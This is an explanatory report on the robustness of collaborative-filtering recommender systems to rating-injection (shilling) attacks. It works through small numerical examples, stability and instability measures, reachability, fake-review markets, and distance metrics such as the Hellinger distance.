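# Robustness of recommender systems to adversarial rating injection attacks

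## How other people's ratings reach a user's recommendations

A recommender system selects a few films, products, songs or news stories to show each user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user based on other users' ratings or clicks. This method assumes that two people who agreed about many things in the past are more likely than two strangers to agree about the next one. It can therefore make a sensible suggestion to someone who has rated thirty films, even if the system has no information about the films' content.

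This pooling of opinions also makes collaborative filtering vulnerable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in their review of the field, *Towards Robust Recommendation*, that anyone's actions can affect anyone else's results, and that the method has no natural means of telling an honest rater from a malicious one. They trace the discussion of deliberate attacks to a 2002 paper by O'Mahony and colleagues. Researchers have since used "shilling", "profile injection" and "poisoning" as heavily overlapping terms for putting ratings into the data to change the recommendations other people receive. Robustness here is the degree to which recommendations stay stable under such an attack.

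### The rating matrix and its neighbourhoods

A recommender system works from a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. Each cell holds the user's rating of the item, often a whole number from 1 to 5, or stays empty if the user never rated it. If a service records only clicks or purchases, the cell holds a simple mark instead. An account's row is called its profile. Most cells are empty, and the recommender has to estimate the missing values. For example, MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings that researchers often use, has 1,000,209 ratings from 6,040 users on 3,706 films, which fill about 4.5% of the cells.

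The older method predicts a user's rating of an item from the ratings of similar users, called neighbours. The system compares the user's row of ratings with the row of each person who has rated the item, usually measuring similarity with a correlation coefficient or the cosine of the angle between the two rows. It then keeps the few most similar people and averages their ratings of the item, giving closer neighbours more weight. For example, if two neighbours with similarities 0.9 and 0.6 rated a film 4 and 2, the prediction is (0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 3.2.

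Now a stranger opens an account, copies the user's own ratings so that their similarity is 1, and gives the film a 5. If the system averages over all three neighbours, the prediction rises to 3.92. If it uses only the two most similar neighbours, the new account adds a high rating and also displaces the neighbour who disliked the film, whose rating no longer counts, so the prediction rises to 4.53.

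A variant compares columns (films) instead of rows (users). It predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of similar films, where two films are similar if the same people tend to rate them alike. Other people can still interfere with the prediction because their ratings help determine which films are similar, but their influence is less direct. Cheng and colleagues report that, in some of the studies they reviewed, well-informed attacks succeeded against the row-based method, while the column-based method tended to be more robust.

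### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item by a vector, a short list of numbers, rather than using explicit neighbours. It predicts a user's rating of an item as the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. For example, a user with the vector (1.5, 0.5) and a film with the vector (2, 1) have a predicted rating of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The numbers in one position may correspond to something recognisable, such as how violent a film is and how much a user likes violence, but these meanings come from fitting the model and nobody assigns them in advance.

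The fitting is a least-squares problem. The system looks for the vectors that make the sum of

(actual rating − inner product of user vector and item vector)²

as small as possible over all the ratings it has, usually with a penalty on long vectors to keep the model from chasing noise. If the user vectors stay fixed and the penalty is left aside, each item's vector has an exact solution that depends only on the people who rated that item. With vectors of a single number, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the raters' vectors and r₁, r₂ and so on their ratings, the item's vector is

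q = (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

When every rater's vector is 1, this is just the mean rating.

When a user changes their rating of an item, the item's vector changes, and so does its inner product with other users' vectors. This affects even users who have never rated the item and have no rated items in common with the first user. If the item's new score for one of these users passes that of a competing item, that user's recommendations change. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, calculate one user's influence on another in this way. They hold the user vectors fixed and solve again for the item vectors, because they consider it infeasible to retrain a whole recommender after every interaction.

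That is a simplification, because in a full retraining the user vectors change too. The vectors of people who rated the altered item no longer fit its new vector, so the system adjusts them, which in turn shifts the vectors of other items those people have rated. A changed rating of one film can therefore alter, perhaps only slightly, the predicted score of another film that the attacker never touched. This influence does not depend on matrix factorisation. Sharma and colleagues also study a design in which a neural network computes each item's vector from the history of ratings the item has received, and there too a new rating changes the scores predicted for other users.

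### From scores to what a user sees

The user sees the items that the system selects using predicted scores, not the scores themselves. The selection rule therefore affects how much an attack accomplishes.

The simplest rule is a top-K list: sort the items the user has not yet rated by predicted score and show the first K of them, say ten. Under this rule a score can rise a long way without any visible effect and then, with one more small push, change the list. The alternative is to choose at random, with better odds for higher scores. The usual version is the softmax policy, which recommends item j with probability

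exp(beta × score of j) / sum of exp(beta × score) over all items.

The parameter beta sets how strongly the scores affect which item the system shows. At 0, every item is equally likely. As beta grows, the top-scored item becomes more likely, until the system shows it almost every time. The probabilities for all items make up the user's recommendation distribution. This distribution is useful for measuring an attack because any change in the gaps between scores alters it, even a change too small to reorder the items.

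### A small example

From here on, this report uses an example small enough to check by hand, in which every vector is a single number. Three users, each with the vector 1, have given item X a rating of 3, so X has the vector 3. A fourth user, also with the vector 1, has not rated X or two other items, A and B. This user's predicted scores are 3.5 for A, 3.25 for B and 3.0 for X, so a system that shows only one item shows A.

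Suppose one of the three raters changes their rating of X from 3 to 5. The mean of 3, 3 and 5 is 3.67, so X now ranks above A. The fourth user sees X in A's place without having done anything. If the system shows two items, the list changes from A and B to X and A, and B drops out even though nobody changed its ratings.

Suppose instead that the three ratings stay as they are and a newcomer with the vector 1 adds a 5. The mean of the four ratings is 3.5, which only ties with A. A second such newcomer raises it to 3.8. An edit raises the mean more than an added rating here because it replaces a 3 with a 5, while an added 5 leaves all the old ratings in the average.

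The table gives these results and the probability that the softmax policy recommends X to the fourth user. Sharma and colleagues compare these two values of beta in their experiments.

| Change to the data | Ratings of X | Score of X | Probability of X, beta 0.8 | Probability of X, beta 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 27% | 6% |
| One rating edited from 3 to 5 | 3, 3, 5 | 3.67 | 39% | 64% |
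| One 5 added | 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.5 | 35% | 44% |
| Two 5s added | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 41% | 78% |

The same edit adds about 12 percentage points at the lower beta and 58 at the higher. This doesn't establish a general rule about beta, because its effect depends on how close the scores were before the edit. If X had started far below A, a high beta would have meant that X was almost never shown, either before or after the edit.

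The attack looks easy in this example partly because X has only three ratings, and an obscure item is much easier to move than a popular one. The average film in MovieLens-1M has about 270 ratings. If X had that many, all of them 3, changing one to 5 would raise its mean by less than 0.01, and the attacker would have to change 68 to move X past A.

It also assumes that the new accounts have the vector 1, which an attacker cannot choose directly because the system calculates each account's vector from its other ratings. The wrong vector can make the attack fail. If a new account with the vector 2 rates X at 5, the formula gives (9 + 10) / (3 + 4), or 2.71, and X goes down. A vector of 2 means that the account rates everything generously, so its 5 implies an item worth only 2.5. With longer vectors, the direction matters as well. A high rating from an account whose tastes resemble the fourth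 user's will tend to raise X for that user, while one from an account with opposite tastes can lower it.

### What an attacker can change

An injected rating is one that an attacker adds to the data through a new or existing account. An edited rating is an existing rating in which the attacker changes only the value. A fake profile is an account that an attacker creates, together with its injected ratings.

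Most research on attacks studies fake profiles, because opening accounts is the obvious approach for an outsider. Sharma and colleagues instead measure how much one ordinary user can affect another's recommendations. In one version of their measure, the first user re-rates the last few items in their own history but cannot replace those items with others. In another, the first user rates whatever the system recommends next, which amounts to injecting ratings through an existing account.

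Attackers also have different goals. Some want a particular item, the target item, to be recommended more or less often. A seller promoting a product or demoting a competitor's has a target item but may not care which customers are affected. An attacker may instead want to change the recommendations of a particular person, the target user, and need not favour any item. The instability of the recommendations is the largest change that another user can make to the target user's recommendation distribution, within set limits. In the small example, X is the target item and the fourth user is the target user, but an attack could raise X in thousands of other people's recommendations without changing the fourth user's.

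An attacker who can write anything into the ratings table can produce any recommendations they like, so studies of robustness specify what the attacker is allowed to do.

An attack's success depends as much on the range of permitted ratings as on the number of fake accounts, which Cheng and colleagues call the attack size. In the example, two fake users who rate X at 5 are enough to put it above A. On a scale that stops at 5, one fake account is not enough, but if the system accepted a rating of 50, one account would give X a score of 14.75. An attacker who gives 4s to look less suspicious needs four accounts instead of two.

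The number of ratings per account is usually limited too. A profile with only one rating looks odd and gives the system little to compare with other profiles, so attackers add ratings of other items, called filler. According to Cheng and colleagues, the usual amount of filler is the average number of items in the dataset. If that means items per user, it is about 166 films in MovieLens-1M. When attackers edit past ratings instead, the limit is on how many they may change; Sharma and colleagues tried one to five.

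Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and gradients, and so can calculate how a small change in any rating would change any score. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs, but can still estimate gradients by nudging ratings slightly up and down and comparing the resulting recommendations. Sharma and colleagues describe both kinds of access for an auditor who has permission to intervene on the system. An outsider has less access than that auditor, since people normally cannot see each other's recommendations. Cheng and colleagues add an intermediate, grey-box case, where the attacker knows the type of algorithm but not its parameters, and may train a local imitation on scraped data to test the attack.

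The term "black-box" can mislead readers about how much an attacker needs to know about the ratings. Nearly every attack that Cheng and colleagues tabulate assumes some access to the target system's data, including attacks that require no knowledge of the model. That assumption is modest for a site with public profiles but large for a service that keeps its viewing records private.

### The trade in ratings

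Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes a market in fake Amazon and Google reviews, often arranged through Facebook, in which sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star ratings. Some social media advertisements offer 100 reviews for $180, according to Global News' *True or false?*. In Singapore, 45 businesses have admitted to buying reviews from a provider that wrote them with generative AI and paid people to post them, according to Legal 500's *Singapore’s Watchdog Takes Action Against Fake Review Provider And 45 Businesses* (2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, opened five investigations in March 2026 but had reached no conclusions at that stage. According to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*, only one of them, into the food company Pasta Evangelists, concerns rewards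 for five-star reviews; the others deal with such matters as unpublished one-star reviews and reviews written by staff. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, wrote in October that all five cases were still in progress. These regulators are looking at public reviews and star ratings, which are the same for every visitor. Finding out whether bought ratings also changed anyone's personal recommendations would require comparing what a user was shown with what the same system would have shown without the bought ratings.

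## What it means for recommendations to be stable

Researchers have defined stability in at least four ways. Every definition compares a recommender's output with and without some change to the ratings, but they differ on which ratings change, who changes them, and whether to compare predicted scores, ranked lists or probabilities. A recommender can be stable under one definition but not another.

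### Noisy ratings

Early research on attacks treated stability as part of robustness. *An Evaluation of Neighbourhood Formation on the Performance of Collaborative Filtering* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2004) defines robustness as a system's ability to give consistent predictions when its data contain noise, whether accidental or added deliberately to bias the results.

*Collaborative Recommendation: A Robustness Analysis* (O'Mahony, Hurley, Kushmerick and Silvestre, 2004) divides robustness into accuracy and stability. Accuracy is whether users like what the system recommends after noisy ratings are added to the data. Stability is whether the recommendations change, regardless of whether users like the new ones. If p is the predicted rating before the noise, p′ the predicted rating after it, and r the rating the user would give, accuracy depends on the gap between p′ and r, and stability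 on the gap between p′ and p.

Accuracy and stability can move in opposite directions. In the small example, editing one rating of X from 3 to 5 raised the fourth user's predicted score from 3.0 to 3.67. If this user would have given X a 3.6, the edit reduced the error from 0.6 to 0.07. The tampering made the prediction more accurate, but the system was still unstable because one edited rating moved the prediction by 0.67.

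### Consistency with the system's own predictions

Adomavicius and Zhang (2012), in *Stability of Recommendation Algorithms*, use "stability" for a property that involves no attacker. An algorithm is stable in this sense if adding some of its own predictions to its training data leaves its other predictions unchanged. Suppose a system predicts that a user would give one film a 4 and another a 2. The user watches the first film and rates it 4, as predicted. This rating gives the system no reason to change its prediction for the second film. If that prediction changes anyway, the two original predictions were inconsistent with each other.

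Adomavicius and Zhang, in *Iterative Smoothing Technique for Improving Stability of Recommender Systems*, a workshop paper from the same year, describe a test with two phases. The tester trains a model on the known ratings and predicts all the missing ones. The tester then adds a random selection of these predictions to the data, as if users had submitted them, trains the same algorithm again, and compares the old and new predictions for the cells that are still empty. The result is the root mean squared shift:

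√( sum of (first prediction − second prediction)² / number of cells compared ).

A perfectly stable algorithm has a shift of 0. On the Netflix ratings, the neighbour method that compares users had a shift of 0.47, almost half a star on a scale from 1 to 5, even though every added rating agreed with the system's predictions. A later paper, *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms*, extends the idea of stability from predicted ratings to ranked and top-K lists.

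This kind of stability doesn't protect anyone from manipulation. A system that predicts every film's score as the mean of its ratings passes the test perfectly, because adding the mean to a set of numbers doesn't change their mean. The system in the small example works this way, and one dishonest edit still put X at the top of another person's list.

Conversely, a system's predictions can be badly inconsistent with one another even when no other user can affect them. For example, a system might predict a user's rating of a new film by copying the rating that the same user gave to the film closest to it in length. If the user has given a 90-minute film a 5 and a 150-minute film a 1, the system predicts a 5 for a 115-minute film and a 1 for a 125-minute film. Once the user rates the 115-minute film 5, as predicted, it becomes the closest match for the 125-minute film, whose predicted rating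 jumps from 1 to 5.

### Sensitivity of ranked lists

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, study how much a tiny change in one person's data alters the lists that everyone receives. They train one model on the original data and another on data that differ in a single interaction, such as one song played or one page edited. The change may be a deletion, an insertion or the replacement of one item by another. They remove the randomness from training, so that any difference between the models comes from the data. Each model then ranks the items for every case in a test set, and

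Rank List Sensitivity = average over test cases of the similarity between the two lists.

The name is confusing because a higher value means a more stable model. One of the similarity measures they use is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of items that appear in both top-K lists by the number that appear in either. When the fourth user's list changed from A and B to X and A, the two lists shared one item out of three, so the score was 1/3. The score ignores order, so swapping A and B would leave it at 1.

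Ordinary accuracy measures can miss such changes. They record the rank of the item the user chose next, which may stay the same while the rest of the list changes. Oh and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests treatments based on patients' records. An error in transcribing one patient's voice memo could change the treatment it suggests for another. Nobody intended harm, and the system's average accuracy might not change.

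Rank List Sensitivity is an average, so it can hide a severe effect on a few people. If 999 of 1,000 test cases produce the same list as before and the other produces a list with no items in common with its predecessor, the average Jaccard score is 0.999. Assessing how exposed a particular user is requires a definition of stability that applies to individual users.

### The influence of one user on another

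Sharma and colleagues define instability for a pair of users, where user 2 changes some ratings and user 1's recommendations may change as a result. Their definition uses the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causality.

In Pearl's framework, an equation determines each variable from its causes and background factors. A user's rating, for example, depends on the user's taste, their earlier experience with the system and the item they are shown. The operation do(rating = 5) replaces the equation for the rating with the value 5 and leaves every other equation unchanged.

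This differs from looking at cases in which the user gave a 5. People mostly give 5s to good films, which other people like too, so those films would probably be recommended more often even if the system ignored this user's ratings. The do-operator removes the connection between the rating and the film's quality and leaves only the rating's own effect.

#### Future-k instability

In the version that looks forward, user 2 rates the next k items the system shows them. Write A₁(t) for what the system shows user 1 at time t, A₂(t) for what it shows user 2, and O₂(t) for the ratings user 2 gives in response. Future-k instability is

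max over f₁, …, f_k of E[ d( P(A₁(t+k) | do(O₂(t) = f₁(A₂(t)), …, O₂(t+k−1) = f_k(A₂(t+k−1)))), P(A₁(t+k)) ) ].

Each f is a rule that assigns a rating to any item that might appear. User 2 needs rules because they don't choose the items, and their response to one item can affect which item comes next. P(A₁(t+k)) is user 1's recommendation distribution after k steps if nobody intervenes, and the longer expression beside it is user 1's distribution if user 2 follows the rules. The function d measures the distance between these distributions. E is the average over the item sequences user 2 might see, and the maximum is the largest average distance that any set of rules can produce. With the 3,706 films of MovieLens-1M and k = 5, a full set of rules contains 18,530 ratings, one for each film at each step.

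Suppose the system next shows A to one of the three people who rated X. A's score of 3.5 is the mean of a 3 and a 4, beta is 5, and without any intervention this person would skip the film. We can roughly measure distance as the amount of probability that moves from some items to others. A rating of 1 would lower A's mean to 2.67 and its probability for the fourth user from 73% to 4%, a change of 69 percentage points. A rating of 5 would raise the probability to 97%, a change of 24 points. The future-1 instability for this pair is therefore 69 points, which the person reaches by giving A the lowest possible rating. They can't raise X's rating instead, because the system did not show them X.

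The measure is defined relative to a future in which user 2 behaves as usual. However, the algorithm that Sharma and colleagues use to compute it compares the result with user 1's distribution before any of the k ratings arrive, so even user 2's ordinary, honest ratings count as a disturbance.

#### Past-k instability

The version that looks backward takes the last k items that user 2 rated and changes only the ratings. Let a(t−k), …, a(t−1) be those items and H₂ the record of the items with their ratings. Past-k instability is

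max over f₁, …, f_k of E[ d( P(A₁(t) | do(H₂ = h)), P(A₁(t)) ) ],

where h contains the same items, now with the ratings f₁(a(t−k)), …, f_k(a(t−1)). The average is over the histories that user 2 might actually have had. For a single recorded history there is nothing to average, and the rules reduce to k numbers. The definition as printed compares the probability of one item, j, but the accompanying algorithm compares the whole distribution, as the formula does here.

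When k = 1, four edits are possible for the fourth user and one of the people who gave X a 3. The table shows their effects at beta = 5.

| Edited rating of X | Score of X | Probability of X | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.2% | 6 points |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1% | 5 points |
| 3 (no change) | 3.0 | 6% | 0 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 25% | 19 points |
| 5 | 3.67 | 64% | 58 points |

The past-1 instability is 58 points, even though the rating scale ends at 5. The definitions set no upper limit on ratings, but Sharma and colleagues' algorithms keep every rating between 1 and 5.

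#### Why one looks forward and the other back

Pearl distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions. Future-k instability is interventional because it concerns what would happen if user 2 rated by certain rules from now on, which contradicts nothing already observed. Past-k instability is counterfactual because user 2 has already given the ratings in question. Assessing it requires keeping what is known about the actual history, including which items user 2 rated, while supposing that one part of that history had been different.

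To measure past-k instability, we change up to k ratings in the existing log and train the system again. The result is the largest effect that k false entries in today's data could have, which is the relevant quantity for edited ratings. It doesn't account for how events would have gone if the changed ratings had been real. If user 2 had really given X a 5 last month, the system might have shown them other films afterwards. It might also have shown other people different films, and those people would have added different ratings.

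Both versions describe one person's effect on one other person, so they don't cover an attacker who opens fifty accounts unless the maximum is taken over the ratings of all fifty together.

### Reachability

Dean, Rich and Recht introduced reachability in 2020 to study the opposite relationship, a user's influence on their own recommendations. Curmei, Dean and Recht adapted it in 2021 to systems that choose items at random. In the notation of Sharma and colleagues, the reachability of item j for a user is

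max over f of E[ P(A(t+1) = j | do(O(t) = f(A(t)))) ].

Reachability is the highest probability of seeing item j next that the user can bring about through their own ratings. Instability measures how far the whole distribution can move, rather than the probability of one chosen item. A user would normally want high reachability and low instability. Sharma and colleagues extend the original reachability measure from one step to k steps, again with a forward-looking and a backward-looking version.

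They explain the difference between past and future reachability with the example of a person who sees almost nothing but cat videos. If rating those videos lower in the past would have led to more varied recommendations, past reachability is high, and the narrow selection is partly the person's own doing. If the person starts rating dog videos highly and is still recommended cat videos, future reachability is low, and the person lacks control whatever first caused the narrow selection.

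Reachability and instability can differ widely, as the small example shows. Sharma and colleagues compute reachability by holding the item vectors fixed, so a user's ratings change only that user's vector. If the fourth user's vector becomes p, the predicted scores are 3.5p for A, 3.25p for B and 3.0p for X. Positive ratings always give a positive p here, so X stays last, with a probability below a third, whatever the fourth user does. Another person could raise that probability to 64% with a single edit. The gap is this large partly because each vector has only one number. The matrix factorisation model that Sharma and colleagues test uses vectors of 100 numbers, so a user can change the direction of their vector as well as its length.

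More recent work examines what users can achieve in practice. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures controllability, the degree to which a recommender responds to deliberate guidance. Its simulated users, directed by a language model, see only the recommendations and have a limited number of interactions. After 20 rounds, the recommender had shown them 6.8% of the film noir titles they were trying to find in a MovieLens catalogue. Even with 200 rounds, the best method found about 55% of its targets. Reachability is a theoretical maximum, and people without access to the model may fall well short of it.

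### Does instability harm user agency?

Sharma and colleagues present stability as part of user agency, by which they mean a user's power over their own recommendations, as opposed to the power of outside forces such as other users' behaviour or profiling by an algorithm. They argue that instability harms users because users should have power over what a system recommends to them, and anyone else who can change those recommendations holds some of that power instead of them.

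#### Is it power?

Instability is a maximum, so it measures the effect of the most effective ratings user 2 could give, regardless of how likely user 2 is to give them. In the table, the four possible edits move 22 points of probability on average, compared with the maximum of 58. A slight change, from a 3 to a 2, would move only 5. Most people also don't know whose recommendations their ratings affect or in which direction. They could not use this influence for any purpose, so it is odd to call it power over strangers.

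The maximum makes more sense when an attacker is looking for the most effective edit. An attacker who has copied the public ratings and trained an imitation of the system can calculate which edit has the largest effect, rather than choosing one at random. A low maximum is then reassuring whatever people's motives, because even the worst edit achieves little. A high maximum shows only that an opportunity exists. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people have the knowledge and incentive to exploit it, which neither formula includes.

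#### Does one person's influence reduce another's?

Sharma and colleagues found that matrix factorisation gave users more power to reach items than a recurrent neural network did, but was also less stable. A system that responds more to the user may also respond more to everyone else. The argument may therefore also be wrong to treat influence as a fixed quantity, where more for others means less for the user.

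Removing other people's influence over recommendations does not give the user control over them. A fixed list that an editor chooses has an instability of zero because no rating can alter it, but its readers have no control over it. Sellers can also influence recommendations. To motivate their measure, Sharma and colleagues mention sellers who list the same product several times to make it more likely to be recommended. But the measure considers only changes in ratings, so a shop full of duplicate listings could still have a low instability score.

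#### Would zero be better?

A system with zero instability does not respond to other users' ratings, so it no longer does collaborative filtering. Adomavicius and Zhang mention a system that is perfectly stable by their own definition. It predicts that a user will give every new item the average of that user's past ratings, so it is also immune to other people's ratings. But because these predictions are all the same, it cannot recommend one new item over another.

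This objection rules out making stability as high as possible, but a recommender could still use a great deal of information from other people while limiting the influence of each one. In the previous section, changing one of 270 ratings moved a film's mean by less than 0.01, while changing 68 was enough for the film to overtake its rival. Because the definition covers only one other user at a time, such a system can have low instability for every pair of users and still learn from many users together. For the same reason, low instability doesn't limit the combined influence of one person with 68 accounts.

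#### Does it matter whether the change is an improvement?

Measuring stability as a distance shows how much recommendations change, but not whether they get better or worse. Suppose the person who gave X a 3 meant to press 5 and later corrects the mistake. The correction moves 58 points of the fourth user's recommendations, as much as if a film distributor had paid for the edit. Accuracy, which the 2004 robustness analysis kept separate from stability, would distinguish the two cases if anyone knew how much the fourth user would like X.

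A defender of the argument could answer that agency means control, and that a change users didn't ask for is outside their control even when it turns out well. This is right about the meaning of the word, but it makes the conclusion harder to accept, because people use collaborative filtering to benefit from strangers' opinions. Someone who asks a friend for a film recommendation doesn't lose agency when the friend suggests something unexpected, but they would have a complaint if the friend had secretly been paid to suggest it. Here the harm comes from the deception, and influence matters because it determines how much damage a deception can do.

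### Two hard cases

A shop that shows only the product with the highest mean rating might recommend a pushchair with 270 ratings, all of them 4, over a rival with a mean of 3.5. If the manufacturer recalls the pushchair because of a faulty brake and owners start changing their ratings to 1, each change lowers the mean by about 0.01. The first 44 changes don't affect anyone's recommendations, the 45th produces a tie, and the 46th makes the shop recommend the rival instead.

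Everyone would want the recommendations to change here, because it would be dangerous for the shop to keep promoting the pushchair. But past-1 instability measures the effect of a single user, so it cannot describe a change that many users produce together. When each of the first 44 owners acted, no rating they could have given would have changed the list. The 46th owner did exactly what the others had done, yet could replace the shop's only recommendation.

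*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in recommenders that gather candidates through several parallel search routes. The researchers count a route as responsible for an item's appearance or absence if switching it off would change the outcome after some other changes that would not have altered it by themselves. A route's responsibility is greater when fewer of these other changes are needed. Switching off one route at a time revealed at most 7.45% of the cases of responsibility that the fuller method found.

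The same reasoning would apply if 60 owners had revised their ratings. Undoing one revision would change nothing, but once 14 had been undone, undoing any one of the remaining 46 would be decisive. All 60 owners would therefore share responsibility. Li and colleagues separate this causal responsibility from moral or legal blame. The recall illustrates the difference, since the owners caused the change but did nothing wrong.

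If a competitor had used 46 fake accounts and changed their old ratings from 4 to 1, the data could look exactly the same. The two cases differ in who submitted the ratings and why, but even that distinction can be unclear. In 2008, many players gave the video game *Spore* the lowest rating on Amazon to protest against its copy protection. They were real customers using their own names or accounts, so this was not an attack in the usual sense, which requires false identities. But the ratings would have misled a shopper who only wanted to know whether the game was fun.

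The other case is a single honest reviewer who has rated thousands of products, many of which almost nobody else has rated. Such reviewers have unusual influence. Sharma and colleagues compared the 30 most active users in their data with 30 moderately active ones. The most active users could cause an average future instability of 0.296, compared with 0.194 for the moderately active users, where 0 means no effect. The difference was smaller for edits to past ratings.

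These figures describe what the reviewers could do with carefully chosen ratings. One way to estimate the effect they have actually had is to delete their ratings and see what changes. In the small example, deleting one of the three 3s leaves X with a mean of 3.0, so the reviewer who gave it has had no effect on the fourth user's recommendations, despite a past-1 instability of 58 points.

An honest reviewer with a high instability score is therefore not currently a threat, but an attacker could benefit from stealing the account or bribing the reviewer. The operator could reduce this risk by giving less weight to each rating from very active accounts. For an obscure product with three ratings, however, this would discard some of the little information available, and a reviewer who has tried hundreds of similar products may have the most useful opinion.

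## Measuring how far recommendations have moved

The definition of instability does not specify the distance d between two recommendation distributions. In the examples so far, d was the number of percentage points of probability that moved between items. Sharma and colleagues use the Hellinger distance in their experiments. The choice of distance can change which of two attacks is measured as having moved the recommendations further.

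### The Hellinger distance

Write p for an item's probability before a change and q for its probability afterwards. The squared Hellinger distance is

H² = 1 − sum over items of √(p × q),

and H is the square root of this. If nothing has changed, √(p × q) equals p for every item, the sum is 1 and H is 0. If no item has a positive probability both before and after, every product is 0 and H is 1.

In the small example, with beta set to 1, editing one rating of X from 3 to 5 changes the fourth user's recommendation distribution as follows:

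| Item | Before (p) | After (q) | √(p × q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4192 | 0.3378 | 0.3763 |
| B | 0.3265 | 0.2631 | 0.2931 |
| X | 0.2543 | 0.3991 | 0.3186 |
| Total | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9880 |

So H² is 0.0120 and H is about 0.110. The fourth decimal place in the probabilities is worth keeping, because if we round to three, the "before" column adds up to 0.999 and H comes out as 0.112.

An equivalent formula is

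H² = ½ × sum of (√p − √q)².

H is the straight-line distance between two points, divided by √2, where each point's coordinates are the square roots of one distribution's probabilities. Taking square roots makes the measure more sensitive to rare items. Increasing an item's probability from 0 to 0.01 raises its square root by 0.1, but increasing it from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the square root by only 0.007.

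Authors use different scales for this distance. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, omit the factor of ½, so their version runs from 0 to √2 and would give 0.155 for the example. They note that other authors use the same name for the square of the distance. Readers therefore need to know which version was used to interpret a reported value.

### Other distances between distributions

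The table compares the Hellinger distance with four alternatives, using the same edit.

| Measure | Value in the example | Symmetric? | Range | Triangle inequality? | If an item's probability is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 0.110 | Yes | 0 to 1 | Yes | Finite |
| Total variation | 0.145 | Yes | 0 to 1 | Yes | Finite |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.046 nats | No | 0 to infinity | No | Can be infinite |
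| Jensen-Shannon | 0.012 nats | Yes | 0 to 0.693 nats | Only its square root | Finite |
| L2 | 0.178 | Yes | 0 to 1.414 | Yes | Finite |

Total variation is half the sum of |p − q| over all items. It is the "probability moved" in the earlier examples. X gained 14.5 percentage points and A and B together lost the same amount, so the total variation is 0.145. Total variation also limits how much the average of any bounded score can change. If every film had a violence score from 0 to 1, the edit could change the average violence score of the fourth user's recommendations by at most 0.145.

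The Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats, is the sum of p × ln(p/q). Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the edit gives 0.046 nats from before to after and 0.050 from after to before. It is infinite when an item has a nonzero probability under the first distribution and zero probability under the second. A pure softmax policy never produces a zero, but a system that draws only from its 100 best candidates gives zero probability to everything else. If an attack brings a new item into those 100, the divergence from after to before is infinite, even if the item's new probability is one in a million.

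The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem. It takes the midpoint of the two distributions, computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from each one to the midpoint, and averages the two. Any item with nonzero probability under either distribution also has nonzero probability under the midpoint, so the result is always finite. In the example it is 0.012 nats, almost the same as H². The two are nearly equal for small changes, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is then about four times as large as either.

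L2 is the straight-line distance between the probabilities themselves, rather than their square roots. Sharma and colleagues use its square in a proof, probably because it is convenient. In large catalogues, L2 can be small even when the recommendations change completely. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 songs with equal probability and an attack replaces all of them with 1,000 others. The Hellinger distance and total variation are both 1, as they should be, but L2 is only 0.045 because each individual probability is tiny.

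#### Why the triangle inequality is useful

A distance satisfies the triangle inequality if going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. With such a distance, a limit on each account's influence gives at least a crude limit on the influence of a group. If no single account can move a user's distribution by more than 0.01, fifty accounts acting one after another cannot move it by more than 0.5. This requires the 0.01 limit to hold at each step for the data as changed by earlier accounts, not just for the original ratings.

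The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't support this reasoning. Suppose a system shows one of two films, and attackers reduce the first film's probability from 50% to 25% and then to 10%. The two steps have divergences of 0.144 and 0.092 nats, which add up to 0.236, but the divergence from start to finish is 0.511. Adding the divergences in both directions makes the measure symmetric but doesn't solve this problem, because the steps then total 0.439 and the whole change 0.879.

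### Converting between Hellinger distance and total variation

Total variation is easier to interpret, so it helps to know what a Hellinger distance implies about it. The two always satisfy

H² ≤ total variation ≤ √2 × H.

In the example, these bounds give 0.012 ≤ 0.145 ≤ 0.155. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (Suresh, 2020) gives the same bounds in a slightly different form.

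Both bounds follow from the fact that |p − q| = |√p − √q| × (√p + √q). The difference between two square roots is never larger than their sum, so (√p − √q)² is at most |p − q|. Adding over the items and halving gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the sum of the products |√p − √q| × (√p + √q), and the result is

total variation ≤ H × √(2 − H²),

which is never more than √2 × H.

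The gap between the bounds is wide in the middle of the scale. Sharma and colleagues reported an average future instability of 0.296 for very active users and 0.194 for moderately active ones. If these are Hellinger distances on the scale from 0 to 1, the average probability moved was between 9 and 42 percentage points for the very active users and between 4 and 27 for the moderately active ones. Because these ranges overlap, the averages alone don't show that more probability moved for the very active users. The bounds are much tighter near the ends of the scale. A Hellinger distance of 0.95 means that at least 90 points moved, and a distance of 0.05 means that at most 7 did.

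### How many recommendations it takes to notice

The Hellinger distance is more useful than total variation for judging whether anyone could detect a change. Suppose an auditor knows both distributions and has to decide which one produced a series of independent recommendations. The auditor could report a change when there was none or miss a real one. According to Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, the auditor needs on the order of 1/H² recommendations to get the sum of these two error rates below 1/10. For the edit to X, 1/H² is 83.

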